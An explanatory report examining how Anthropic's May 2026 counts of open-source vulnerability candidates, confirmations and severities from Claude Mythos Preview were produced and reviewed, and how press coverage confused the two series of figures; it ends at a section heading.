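# How Anthropic's May 2026 count of open-source vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview was checked

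## What Anthropic reported in May 2026 and what each number counts

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model from the AI company Anthropic. The company announced it on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release, because it feared attackers would misuse the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's announcement that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and by May Anthropic reported about 50 partners. It invited roughly 150 more in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, too late to affect the May figures.

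The partners mainly search their own software. Anthropic has also run the model on open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and reuse. Nearly all commercial products depend on such software. This scan began in February 2026 with an early snapshot of the model, and by 22 May it had covered more than 1,000 projects. The figure of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in that week's headlines comes from the partners. The 23,019 candidates and the confirmation rate of about nine in ten come from Anthropic's scan.

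On 22 May, Anthropic published the results of the scan in a blog post, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), and on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) that tracks findings from discovery to repair. The post deals mainly with findings that the model itself rated as high or critical in severity, while the dashboard covers findings of every severity. Most of the confusion in the press coverage comes from that difference. Anthropic has since replaced the May dashboard with later counts, and the 2 November version (Anthropic, 2026) also includes findings from other Claude models.

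### Bugs, severity and triage

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, for example to crash a server, read private data or take over a machine. The harm it allows varies widely, even within one program. Mythos Preview scanned wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. One flaw it found lets an attacker forge the certificates that prove a bank's website is genuine, and another writes two bytes past the end of a block of memory. Anthropic lists the first as critical and the second as low severity on its dashboard.

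Those two labels come from a set of four: low, medium, high and critical. Assessors often assign them using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a score out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes a scale for version 3 of the system, on which 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. It is unclear how far Anthropic's ratings follow this scale. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the public records in June and complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that they contain severity labels without the component scores behind them. He thought different assessors might have used different standards.

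Up to three parties rate the severity of any one bug, and the dashboard's glossary, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), defines a separate term for each rating. The Claude-assessed severity is the rating the model gave when it first analysed the finding. The firm-assessed severity comes from an outside security company, and exists only where one has reviewed the finding. The maintainer-assessed severity comes from the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software, who is often a volunteer. "High or critical" can therefore refer to any of the three ratings, and which one it refers to changes partway through Anthropic's own May figures.

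A candidate is a distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produced and nobody has checked yet. In triage, a reviewer reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug and, if it is, rates its severity. Anthropic engaged six outside security firms to do the triage and did a small part of it itself. A candidate that is a real bug is a true positive, and one that is not a bug is a false positive. The true positive rate is the number of true positives divided by the number of candidates reviewed, so it leaves out candidates still waiting for review. Anthropic counts a bug as "confirmed" if it is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

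The process can end with two kinds of public record, both called advisories. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the entry for a single vulnerability in an international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains. The certificate flaw in wolfSSL, for example, is CVE-2026-5194. A GitHub Security Advisory, or GHSA, is a similar notice on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. A bug may have both kinds of advisory. Some bugs have neither, because Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish one, and some maintainers release a fix without any notice.

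### The disclosure window

Someone who finds a vulnerability in other people's software usually tells the maintainer privately and waits to publish the details, so that the maintainer can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the private period is called the disclosure window.

Under the policy in force in May 2026, Anthropic aimed to share details publicly after 90 days, or when a patch came out if that was sooner. After a patch, it would generally wait another 45 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the fix. Garrity called these two statements contradictory, since a patch seems to trigger publication in one and postpone it in the other. They are consistent if "details" means less than "full technical details", but that distinction was not explained in the policy. The policy also allowed exceptions,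 including a 14-day extension for a maintainer who was close to a fix. In Anthropic's technical launch post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) promised to reveal the documents behind their unpublished findings no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting them to the affected party. For a bug that Anthropic reported on 22 May, the 90 days ended on 20 August and the 135 days on 4 October.

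Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for reports made before 1 January 2027. For reports made from that date, the deadline is 30 days for high and critical bugs and 45 days for all others, with a 30-day wait after a patch.

Because of the window, almost nobody outside Anthropic, its reviewers and the maintainers concerned could look at the bugs behind the May totals. For each reported finding still inside the window, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, which lets anyone check later that the company has not altered them. Anthropic wrote on the dashboard that it had "disclosed" 1,596 vulnerabilities, a word that can mislead because it meant only that Anthropic had reported them privately to maintainers. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed this out the next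 day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a mailing list for open-source security. He added that the public list omitted the project and the type of bug until the project had a fix.

### The two series

Side by side, the counts of 22 May run as follows. The percentages are Anthropic's.

| Stage | All-severity count (dashboard) | High-or-critical count (blog post) |
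|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 6,202, on the model's own rating |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of 1,900) | 1,587 (90.6% of 1,752) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | – | 1,094 (62.4% of 1,752) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | – |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | – |
| Total reported | 1,596 | – |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | – |
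| Patched | 97 | – |
| With a public advisory | 88 | – |

Maintainers had received 1,596 reports of all severities by 22 May, and these came by two routes. Reviewers had checked 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates, or about 8%, and confirmed 1,726 of them (90.8%). Of those confirmed, 467 had gone to maintainers. The other 1,129 reports, 71% of the total, skipped triage because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send findings without waiting for a review. The dashboard carries a warning that these direct disclosures may contain false positives. The total of 1,596 is therefore close to the 1,726 confirmed bugs only by coincidence, and the 90.8% confirmation rate does not apply to most of the reports.

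In the last three rows, "acknowledged" means that a maintainer answered the report, whatever the answer was. "Patched" means that a fix was added to the project's own code after the report was sent, though users may not have installed it yet. The bottom row counts the 88 of the 97 patched findings that had a CVE record or a GHSA. Later versions of the dashboard count something else in the corresponding row, so comparing the 88 with the 733 advisories of 2 November overstates the growth. The 733 are identifiers, sometimes two for one finding, and they include findings without a patch, which is why there are more of them than the 629 patched bugs.

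The high-or-critical count starts from the 6,202 candidates that Claude itself rated high or critical, 27% of all candidates. Reviewers checked 1,752 of them. The published figures imply that 165 were false positives, 493 were real bugs of lower severity than Claude had claimed, and 1,094 (62.4%) were real bugs that the reviewers also rated high or critical. Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 high or critical bugs by applying that 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates.

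Anthropic also said that 530 serious bugs had been reported to maintainers, 75 had been patched and 65 had advisories. These figures are not later stages of the count in the right-hand column. To decide which bugs were serious, Anthropic used the maintainer's or the firm's rating where one existed, and the model's own rating for direct disclosures, so the 530 include bugs that no reviewer had seen.

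The two columns overlap almost completely at the review stage. If the 1,752 reviewed findings in the post all belong to the 1,900 on the dashboard, as they should, then the model had rated 92% of the reviewed findings as serious. Only 148 reviewed findings lay outside that group, and 139 of those proved real. The subtraction is approximate because the dashboard lists all 1,900 as reviewed by outside firms, although Anthropic reviewed a few itself. The two true positive rates, 90.8% and 90.6%, are so close because they describe nearly the same set of findings, so neither is independent support for the other.

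### How the press mixed them up

Several outlets joined the columns into one sequence. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*, a news story on the update, said that 1,900 findings had gone to review and 1,726 were confirmed, "including over 1,000" of high or critical severity. Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* repeated the wording. The 1,094 serious bugs are probably among the 1,726, so the sentence is not false, but it gives the wrong denominator for them. The Hacker News went from 6,202 to 1,726 to 1,094, as though reviewers had examined the 6,202 and found 1,726 of them real. The correct middle figure is 1,587. The article also counted the 6,202 as part of the partners' 10,000.

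The mistake is easy to miss because dividing 1,094 by 1,726 gives 63.4%, only one point away from Anthropic's 62.4%. But the 1,726 include about 139 bugs that the model had rated medium or low, and the 1,094 exclude any of those that a firm may have upgraded, so the result has no clear meaning. Of the 1,752 findings that the model called serious and reviewers checked, 1,094 (62.4%) were real and serious. Those 1,094 were 68.9% of the 1,587 findings that were real. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* both paired the 1,094 with the 1,752.

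SecurityWeek reported 65 advisories, while The Hacker News reported 88. The numbers differ because the first covers only bugs rated high or critical and the second covers bugs of every severity.

Some coverage also got the number of projects wrong. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* said that Anthropic had pointed the model at 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidates. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, as Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* correctly says, and 281 is the number that had received at least one report by 22 May. Neither figure is the number of projects in which the model found something. Dividing the candidates by 281 gives an average of 82 per project, while dividing by the number scanned gives at most 23. The Hacker News erred in the other direction when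 it described the 6,202 flaws as "impacting more than 1,000 open-source projects", since the model may not have found a serious flaw in every project Anthropic scanned.

At the time of Anthropic's count, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of them, or 6%. A caption in The Decoder compared the 97 patches with "23,019 vulnerabilities", which makes the share 0.4%. That larger figure counts candidates, which Slashdot also described as 23,000 vulnerabilities in its headline.

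## How Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidates

Anthropic has not published a full account of the scan behind the May figures. The best available guide to how it found the 23,019 candidates is the 7 April launch post by Carlini and colleagues, which describes Anthropic's search method. Anthropic confirmed in August that the open-source scan worked in broadly the same way, though it may have changed details between February and May. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the scan used many independent agents in parallel, each pointed at one codebase, module or file. An agent here is a copy of the model that can run commands and act on the results.

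### The search procedure

Each search takes place in a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection, which holds the project's source code and a working copy of the program. The researchers start Mythos Preview through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a paragraph of instructions that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The instructions are general on purpose. Long checklists led to fewer novel bugs, according to Anthropic's 27 May 2026 guide, *Using LLMs to secure source code*.

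Before the search starts, the model rates every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or reads raw data from the internet may get a 5. Each agent then focuses on a different file, starting with the highest rated. This lets many agents work at once and makes it less likely that hundreds of them will report the same bug.

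The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It can repeat this as needed, adding its own debugging code. It then either states that it found no bug or writes a report with steps to reproduce the bug and a proof of concept, which is an input or script that triggers it.

A final Mythos Preview agent then receives the report with the question "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?" The word "interesting" is meant to exclude bugs that are real but trivial, such as one that one user in a million would encounter in obscure circumstances.

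In this last step, the model checks its own work, and the April version looks fairly lenient. Anthropic's May guide recommended a stricter version, in which the checking agent works in a fresh container and starts from the assumption that the finding is false. It sees the finding but none of the first agent's reasoning, because it may otherwise simply agree. Among the teams Anthropic had worked with, adding a hostile checker of this kind roughly halved the rate of unexploitable findings. Also requiring the checker to build a working proof of concept brought false positives close to zero. The April question, by contrast, encourages the agent to confirm the report, and Carlini and colleagues do not say whether the agent had to run the proof of concept again.

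The researchers report that about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. The runs found a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash the machine, along with several dozen other findings. That is less than $20 a run and probably a few hundred dollars a finding, which suggests that most runs produced nothing new. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000. The Linux kernel took several thousand scans, but the researchers do not state their cost. These programs are among the most heavily examined anywhere, so they are a poor basis for estimating the cost of the whole scan, which Anthropic did not publish.

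### What a machine can confirm

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety bugs, partly because a machine can check them. Programs written in C or C++ manage memory directly, and a mistake can make them read or write outside the block they reserved, or use a block they have already released. A tool called AddressSanitizer adds checks for these errors when a program is compiled. If the program then makes an invalid memory access while running, the tool reports the type of error and where it happened. A plausible but mistaken bug report fails this test because its proof of concept runs without triggering an error.

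The researchers wrote that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They had not encountered a false positive in FFmpeg, and they noted that all 112 bugs an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox turned out to be real. But a real bug is not always a security vulnerability. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the 112 reports included 22 vulnerabilities, about one in five. The team had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Mozilla had encouraged them to submit everything that caused a crash, even when they were unsure that it mattered for security.

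A crash proves there is a bug, but an attacker may have no way to reach it, for example if the faulty code runs only on input that outsiders cannot supply. A crash also doesn't show how much an attacker could gain. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash from each on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, a handful on the next two, and ten on the highest, where the attacker takes full control of the program's execution.

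Developers may reject a finding even when the attack works. One team described in Anthropic's guide had a 40% false positive rate, although its findings were reproducible and its proofs of concept worked. The developers had rejected the findings because they did not fit the project's threat model, which defines the inputs the project trusts and the attackers it defends against.

Logic bugs are harder to confirm. In a logic bug, the code runs without technical errors but does something that its specification or security rules forbid. A login page might let in a user without a password, or a cryptography library might accept a forged certificate. AddressSanitizer would detect neither bug, since every memory access is valid. A demonstration still helps, because a reviewer can present the forged certificate and watch the library accept it. But somebody first has to decide what the program should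 have refused, which requires understanding what the code is for. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work for logic bugs.

Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026), a sample search system released with the guide, shows the difference. It is not the code used for the open-source scan. By default, it looks for memory bugs in C and C++, and an input counts only if it crashes the program three times out of three and a separate agent then reproduces the crash in a fresh container. Anyone who adapts the system to another type of bug has to choose a new signal to replace the crash. Anthropic tells users to expect more false positives among findings that come from reading the code without running it.

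How the 23,019 candidates divide between these types is unknown. About two thirds of the individual CVE records that Anthropic listed on the November dashboard were for memory bugs. The rest included login bypasses, forged signatures and ways of injecting commands into a database. Those records cover only bugs that were already public, some of them found by other Claude models, so the mix among the May candidates could be quite different.

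### What counts as a candidate

Anthropic's glossary defines a candidate as a "distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis", counted "before any triage". A hypothesis need not come with a crash, and Anthropic says in its guide that its own team has had good results from analysing source code alone. Some of the 23,019 candidates may therefore be suspicions that no agent tested on a running program.

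It is also unclear whether the count was taken before or after the final agent's check. "Before any triage" could mean that it includes reports the final agent rejected. On the May dashboard, however, Anthropic wrote that it adds candidates to a list for human triage, which suggests that they had already passed the check. The model rated 73% of the candidates as medium or low severity, which is a lot for a list that is supposed to exclude minor bugs. But a medium bug can still be worth reporting, so the ratings don't settle the question. If the count includes rejected reports, the candidates nobody has reviewed could be considerably worse than those the security firms saw.

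The count measures the size of the review queue, which helps in planning how many reviewers the work needs. It does not show how many vulnerabilities are new, can be reached by an attacker, or would do serious harm. Anthropic looks for existing fixes only after a reviewer has confirmed that a bug is real, so a candidate may be a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed. The severity of an unreviewed candidate is the model's own estimate, and reviewers often lowered such estimates for the candidates they checked.

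An outside experiment gives some idea of how easily this kind of search produces plausible candidates. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) took six published bugs that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview or that the researchers could link to it with high confidence. They gave three other models the files containing the bugs and asked them to find a vulnerability. In 54 attempts, the models submitted 53 candidates. Six matched the bug being tested, and a seventh described another of the six bugs, in the same file.

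The other 46 were not necessarily wrong, since a file can contain bugs that nobody has published. The experiment also differed from Anthropic's scan in using weaker models and checking agents that worked from the source code alone. One of the models is listed in the paper as Claude Opus 4.7, but its identifier there includes a date in May 2025. The results are therefore weak evidence of Mythos Preview's accuracy, but they do show that a model can submit roughly one candidate per attempt while missing most of the known bugs in the code it examines.

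### How one bug can become several candidates

Giving each agent its own file reduces duplicates but doesn't prevent them, because a bug's effects often spread beyond the file that contains it. If a function fails to check the length of its input, and code in two other files calls that function, the agents assigned to those two files can each trigger the fault and write a separate report. Anthropic notes that scanners often flag one bug in several places, or report several symptoms of a single cause. For example, a scanner may report a missing login check in a web application once for every page the check should have protected. One team in the guide added more agents and search areas and got "tons of issues", most of them duplicates.

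Copied code causes a different problem, because the same bug can appear in more than one place. David and Gervais's experiment includes a FreeBSD operating system bug that exists in two versions of the same file, one inside the kernel and one outside it. They treat the bug as a single target. If two agents each worked on one version, they could report it twice, which would also be defensible because Anthropic's guide counts repeated flaws separately when each needs its own fix. Conversely, a single FFmpeg file in the experiment contains two unrelated bugs.

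The guide suggests removing duplicates in two steps. A simple program first merges findings of the same type that lie within ten lines of each other in one file, and a model then compares the causes of those that remain. Another method is to fix one bug and see which other proofs of concept stop working. In Anthropic's earlier search with Opus 4.6 in February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had the model itself remove duplicate crashes.

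A program can crash far from the mistake that caused the crash. On the November dashboard, the title of one finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, gives the location as line 827 of sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc. That file is part of the error-checking tool, so the title shows where the tool detected the fault, which may not be where the programmer made the mistake. Unrelated bugs can share such a location, so sorting by location could merge them and make the count too low. The FreeRDP finding has two CVE numbers.

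The word "distinct" in the glossary implies that Anthropic removed some duplicates before it counted the candidates, but the company has not said how. It evidently missed some, because in November it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic has not named the 1,000 or more projects it scanned, or said how many runs each project got or how many reports the final agent rejected. Without the number of runs, outsiders cannot tell whether a project with few candidates has good code or was only searched briefly. The number of rejected reports would show how often the model's first answer failed its own check.

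The number of runs matters because what a search finds depends heavily on how long it lasts and where the agents look. In the August paper, Anthropic compared two ways of searching 15 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Independent agents, each assigned to a part of the code, found 21 vulnerabilities while processing 6.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A team of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose their own targets found 266, using 27 million tokens. About half of the team's findings lay outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so the independent agents missed most of what the team found. Anthropic used the independent method for its scan, so the 23,019 candidates are not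 a complete count of the flaws in the projects scanned.

When Coopersmith looked at the list of hashes on Anthropic's dashboard on 23 May, it had 1,611 entries, about 7% of the number of candidates. For the remaining candidates, more than 21,000, Anthropic had published nothing that would let an outsider check later that the model had found them by that date.

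## What the security firms checked and what they confirmed

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that the company had given no false positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that outside experts could not validate the claims because Anthropic had withheld the model. The May figures partly address the complaint about false positives. By 22 May, human reviewers had checked 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates and rejected 174.

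### How a review works

A candidate selected for triage goes to one of six security firms or, in a few cases, to Anthropic's own staff. The reviewer starts by reproducing the problem. Anthropic's record of each finding has fields for the exact version of the code, the location of the suspected flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and a digital fingerprint of the proof of concept. A reviewer who has all of this can build the same version of the program, run it on the same input and see what happens.

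Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used cryptography library, says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that an engineer can verify a report right away when the model has supplied a working exploit. A finding that comes only from reading the code probably takes longer to check, because the reviewer has to build the demonstration.

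The reviewer then decides whether the problem is a real bug and, if it is, gives it a new severity rating. The model's rating is already recorded by then, and Anthropic does not say whether reviewers see it before choosing theirs. Seeing it could pull their ratings towards the model's. A firm can revise its rating later.

After the reviewer confirms a bug, Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists. Finally, the firm or Anthropic writes a detailed report to the maintainer. Under its current disclosure policy, Anthropic labels reports of bugs first found by AI and includes a candidate patch if its tools have produced one. Anthropic says it takes this much care because maintainers already receive large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports.

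Manual review is slow. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), posted on 8 October, that it had found more than 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed only about 6,000. The dashboard's review total rose by 4,476 in the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November, or about 27 a day for all the firms together. At that pace, the 21,119 candidates still waiting on 22 May would take more than two years to review, even if the model found no more.

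### Who the reviewers are

It is unclear which six firms did the work. The dashboard's About page has a heading for them, but the text under it doesn't name them.

The security company Calif may be one of these firms. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, an index run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 12 advisories credited to "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Two more name an Anthropic researcher alongside the company. These credits show that Calif and Anthropic worked together on some bugs, but not that Calif reviewed candidates from the open-source scan, since Calif could have used a model to look for bugs itself.

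Anthropic wrote that it had "engaged" the firms for this purpose, which suggests that it pays them, but the terms are not public. The terms could affect the results, because a firm paid for each confirmed bug would have a reason to confirm doubtful findings, while a firm paid for its time would not. The firms also have reputations to protect, since they help notify maintainers, who would soon notice if one kept sending them bad reports. None of the six is known to have published its own results, so the totals come from Anthropic alone.

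The reviewers may have been strict. During the February search with the older model Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini and colleagues brought in outside researchers as the number of findings grew, and they designed the process to keep false positives from reaching maintainers. If the six firms had the same aim, they would have rejected findings they were unsure about, and some of the 174 rejected findings could be real bugs. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may have confirmed false findings or rejected real ones.

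### The two confirmation rates

The true positive rate was 90.8% on the dashboard, which covers every severity, and 90.6% in the blog post, which covers only findings the model had rated high or critical. Subtracting the blog post's figures from the dashboard's gives a rough idea of what happened to the findings rated medium or low.

| Model's own rating | Candidates | Reviewed | Share reviewed | Real | True positive rate |
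|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 6,202 | 1,752 | 28% | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Medium or low (by subtraction) | 16,817 | about 148 | about 0.9% | about 139 | about 94% |
| All | 23,019 | 1,900 | 8% | 1,726 | 90.8% |

The middle row is approximate because the dashboard's 1,900 may leave out the few reviews that Anthropic's staff did. In that case, more than 148 of the reviewed findings had a lower rating. The correction is unlikely to be large, since even 100 reviews by Anthropic's staff would raise the share of lower-rated candidates reviewed only from 0.9% to 1.5%.

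A candidate that the model rated high or critical was therefore about 32 times as likely to be reviewed as other candidates. This was deliberate, as Anthropic said in May that the firms aimed to report "human-reviewed critical- or high-severity vulnerabilities" to maintainers. Starting with the bugs that look most dangerous is a sensible way to protect users, but it makes the reviewed findings unrepresentative of all the candidates. If reviewers had picked 1,900 candidates at random, only about 512 would have had a high or critical rating.

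Anthropic's data do not support applying the 90.8% rate to all 23,019 candidates, which would give about 20,900 real bugs, and Anthropic did not publish that figure. Almost three quarters of the candidates are rated medium or low, so the total depends mainly on how many of those are real, and reviewers had checked hardly any of them. If 90.6% of the serious candidates are real, they account for about 5,600 bugs. The total would then be about 20,800 if 90% of the lower-rated candidates are also real, about 14,000 if half are, and about 9,800 if a quarter are.

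The 139 real bugs among the 148 seem to favour the highest of these totals, but the 148 may not be representative of the lower-rated candidates. A random sample of that size would be large enough to place the true positive rate for all the lower-rated candidates probably between 89% and 97%. But reviewers were concentrating on serious findings at the time, and Anthropic has not explained why they also looked at these. Some may have come with an unusually clear crash, or may have been in code that a reviewer was already examining for another reason. Either would make them more likely to be real than the average candidate.

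The software supply chain company Echo made a similar point about the reviewed findings as a whole. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Echo thought the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random draw, so the 90.8% might describe only the best candidates. The article also said that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. That is a slight overstatement, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them straight to maintainers, some of whom may have checked them. Nobody outside the company had seen the remaining 20,000 or so.

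It is hard to say whether the unreviewed candidates are less likely to be real. In the February search, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, Claude reordered its findings before any human researcher saw them. If Mythos Preview did the same in the later scan, the reviewers may have received the findings it rated most likely to be real. But minor bugs are not necessarily more doubtful, since a machine can confirm a minor memory error as easily as a dangerous one. The true positive rate also did not fall as the firms reviewed more findings. It was 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November, although the firms were still prioritizing serious findings and the later total includes other Claude models.

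### What Anthropic counts as a true positive

The true positive rate includes bugs that someone else had already reported. VulnCheck mentions an OpenSSL bug for which the security company AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. The model is right that such a bug exists, but the maintainers gain nothing from a second report. A flaw that the project has already fixed in a newer version can also count as a true positive.

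The rate also includes "won't fix" bugs, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair. Anthropic says this is typically because the bug lies outside the project's threat model or affects code that a user's input does not normally reach. For example, a program might crash when it reads a damaged settings file. If only the machine's owner can edit that file, the maintainer may reasonably decide that the crash doesn't help an attacker.

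Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about what a firm confirms. When describing the review, Anthropic says the firms assess whether a finding is "a real bug", but when defining the rate, it says they determine whether the finding is "a real vulnerability". Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox showed that the two can differ a great deal. "Bug" seems more accurate, since the rate includes bugs in code that is rarely reachable.

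Anthropic uses the broad definition because it relies on the firms to report how many bugs they have confirmed, and it learns whether a maintainer plans to fix a bug only later, after the maintainer has received and assessed the report. On 22 May, 1,259 of the 1,726 confirmed bugs (73%) had not yet gone to a maintainer through the review process, so most had no maintainer's verdict to count.

This explains the "won't fix" bugs better than it explains the duplicates. A reviewer can search a project's public bug tracker and recent changes without waiting for anyone to reply, and Anthropic already checks for fixes before it sends a report. Anthropic could have said how many of the 1,726 it knew were duplicates. The number would have been incomplete, because outsiders can't see private reports that maintainers may be working on, but it would have given readers a better idea of how many of the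 confirmed bugs were new.

It is also unclear how Anthropic counted a bug that Mythos Preview found twice. The May dashboard mentions only bugs that had "already been reported", and the glossary refers to "duplicates" without saying whether these include copies of Anthropic's own findings. If both copies went to review and both were real, the bug may have been counted twice in the 1,726. The question came up again in November, when Anthropic marked many of its reported findings as duplicates of one another. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity wondered how the later rate of 94.2% accounted for these duplicates.

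Anthropic warned that the number of true positives "should only be taken as one proxy for impact". It called the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one because patches take a long time to create. The 90.8% is more useful as evidence that the model rarely made up bugs among the findings the firms checked.

### A later test that separated out the duplicates

In October 2026, Anthropic published results from an early version of OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that the service sends projects the model's reports without human review. Penetration testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. According to Help Net Security, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for coordinated disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

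Under the definition Anthropic used in May, 96 of the 97 findings (99%) would be true positives, meaning that the bug existed. Only 85 of the 97 (88%) were worth reporting, because the other 12 gave the maintainers nothing new to fix.

The same gap could noticeably change the May figures. If duplicates had made up the same share of the real bugs then, about 200 of the 1,726 would have been duplicates, leaving roughly 1,530 new bugs, or 80% of the 1,900 reviewed. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the testers examined a later tool, which may repeat known bugs more or less often than the scan did. The sample was also only 97 findings, so even if the testers had chosen them at random, the share worth reporting could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%.

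The results list no bugs as real and new but not worth reporting, such as those outside a project's threat model. The scanner may have produced none, or the disclosure criteria may not exclude them, in which case maintainers might have turned down some of the 85. Anthropic admitted that the scanner's reports can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. Maintainers who sign up can tell Anthropic which inputs an attacker might control and how they want severity rated, both of which an outside reviewer may have to guess.

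### What is missing from the results

Anthropic has not said how it chose 1,752 of the 6,202 serious candidates for review. If the choice was random, the 90.6% figure would be accurate for the whole group to within about 1.5 percentage points. But the firms might instead have started with the most important projects, or with findings that came with a working proof of concept. Anthropic says it contacts maintainers according to the severity of the findings and the number of reports they are already dealing with. If it sent findings to the firms in a similar order, projects whose maintainers had time to spare would be overrepresented in the sample.

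Anthropic has not published any data on how often the firms agree with one another. It says that one of the six firms assessed each finding, so most findings probably had no second opinion. Anthropic could measure agreement by giving two firms the same 100 findings, without telling either what the other had decided, and counting the disagreements. The firms would probably agree on most crashes, which either happen or don't, but they might disagree more often about whether code breaks a login rule that the project never wrote down. Publishing each firm's confirmation rate would also help, because the 90.8% average could combine a firm that accepts nearly every finding with one that accepts far fewer.

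The results are not broken down by type of bug either. Logic bugs are harder to confirm than memory bugs, so their true positive rate could be much lower. In an invented example that fits the published totals, four fifths of the reviewed findings are memory bugs and 98% of those are real. The overall rate would then be 90.8% even if only 62% of the logic bugs were real.

The May dashboard broke down by type the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, but calculating a true positive rate for each type would also require the number of findings of that type that the firms rejected. Anthropic has not said why the firms rejected the 174 findings. The firms may have been unable to reproduce some, and others may have described behaviour that the developers intended. Outsiders are unlikely to find out from the public ledger, because it lists only findings that Anthropic has reported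 or plans to report.

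## How severe the confirmed bugs were, and the projection of 3,900

The security firms disagreed with Mythos Preview much more often about how serious a bug was than about whether it was real. Of the 1,587 real bugs that the model had rated high or critical, the firms kept 1,094 in those two categories and lowered the other 493 (31%) to medium or low. Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities assumes that reviewers would treat the model's 4,450 unreviewed high or critical findings the same way.

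Judging how severe a bug is can be harder than confirming that it exists, because severity depends on what an attacker could do with it. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that lets a malicious video write a few bytes outside the memory set aside for it. Errors of this type can let an attacker take over a program, but the researchers thought this one would be hard to exploit and did not consider it critical. They called the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw the most critical they had found in that system, although it only lets a remote attacker crash the machine repeatedly.

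### The 198 reports of April

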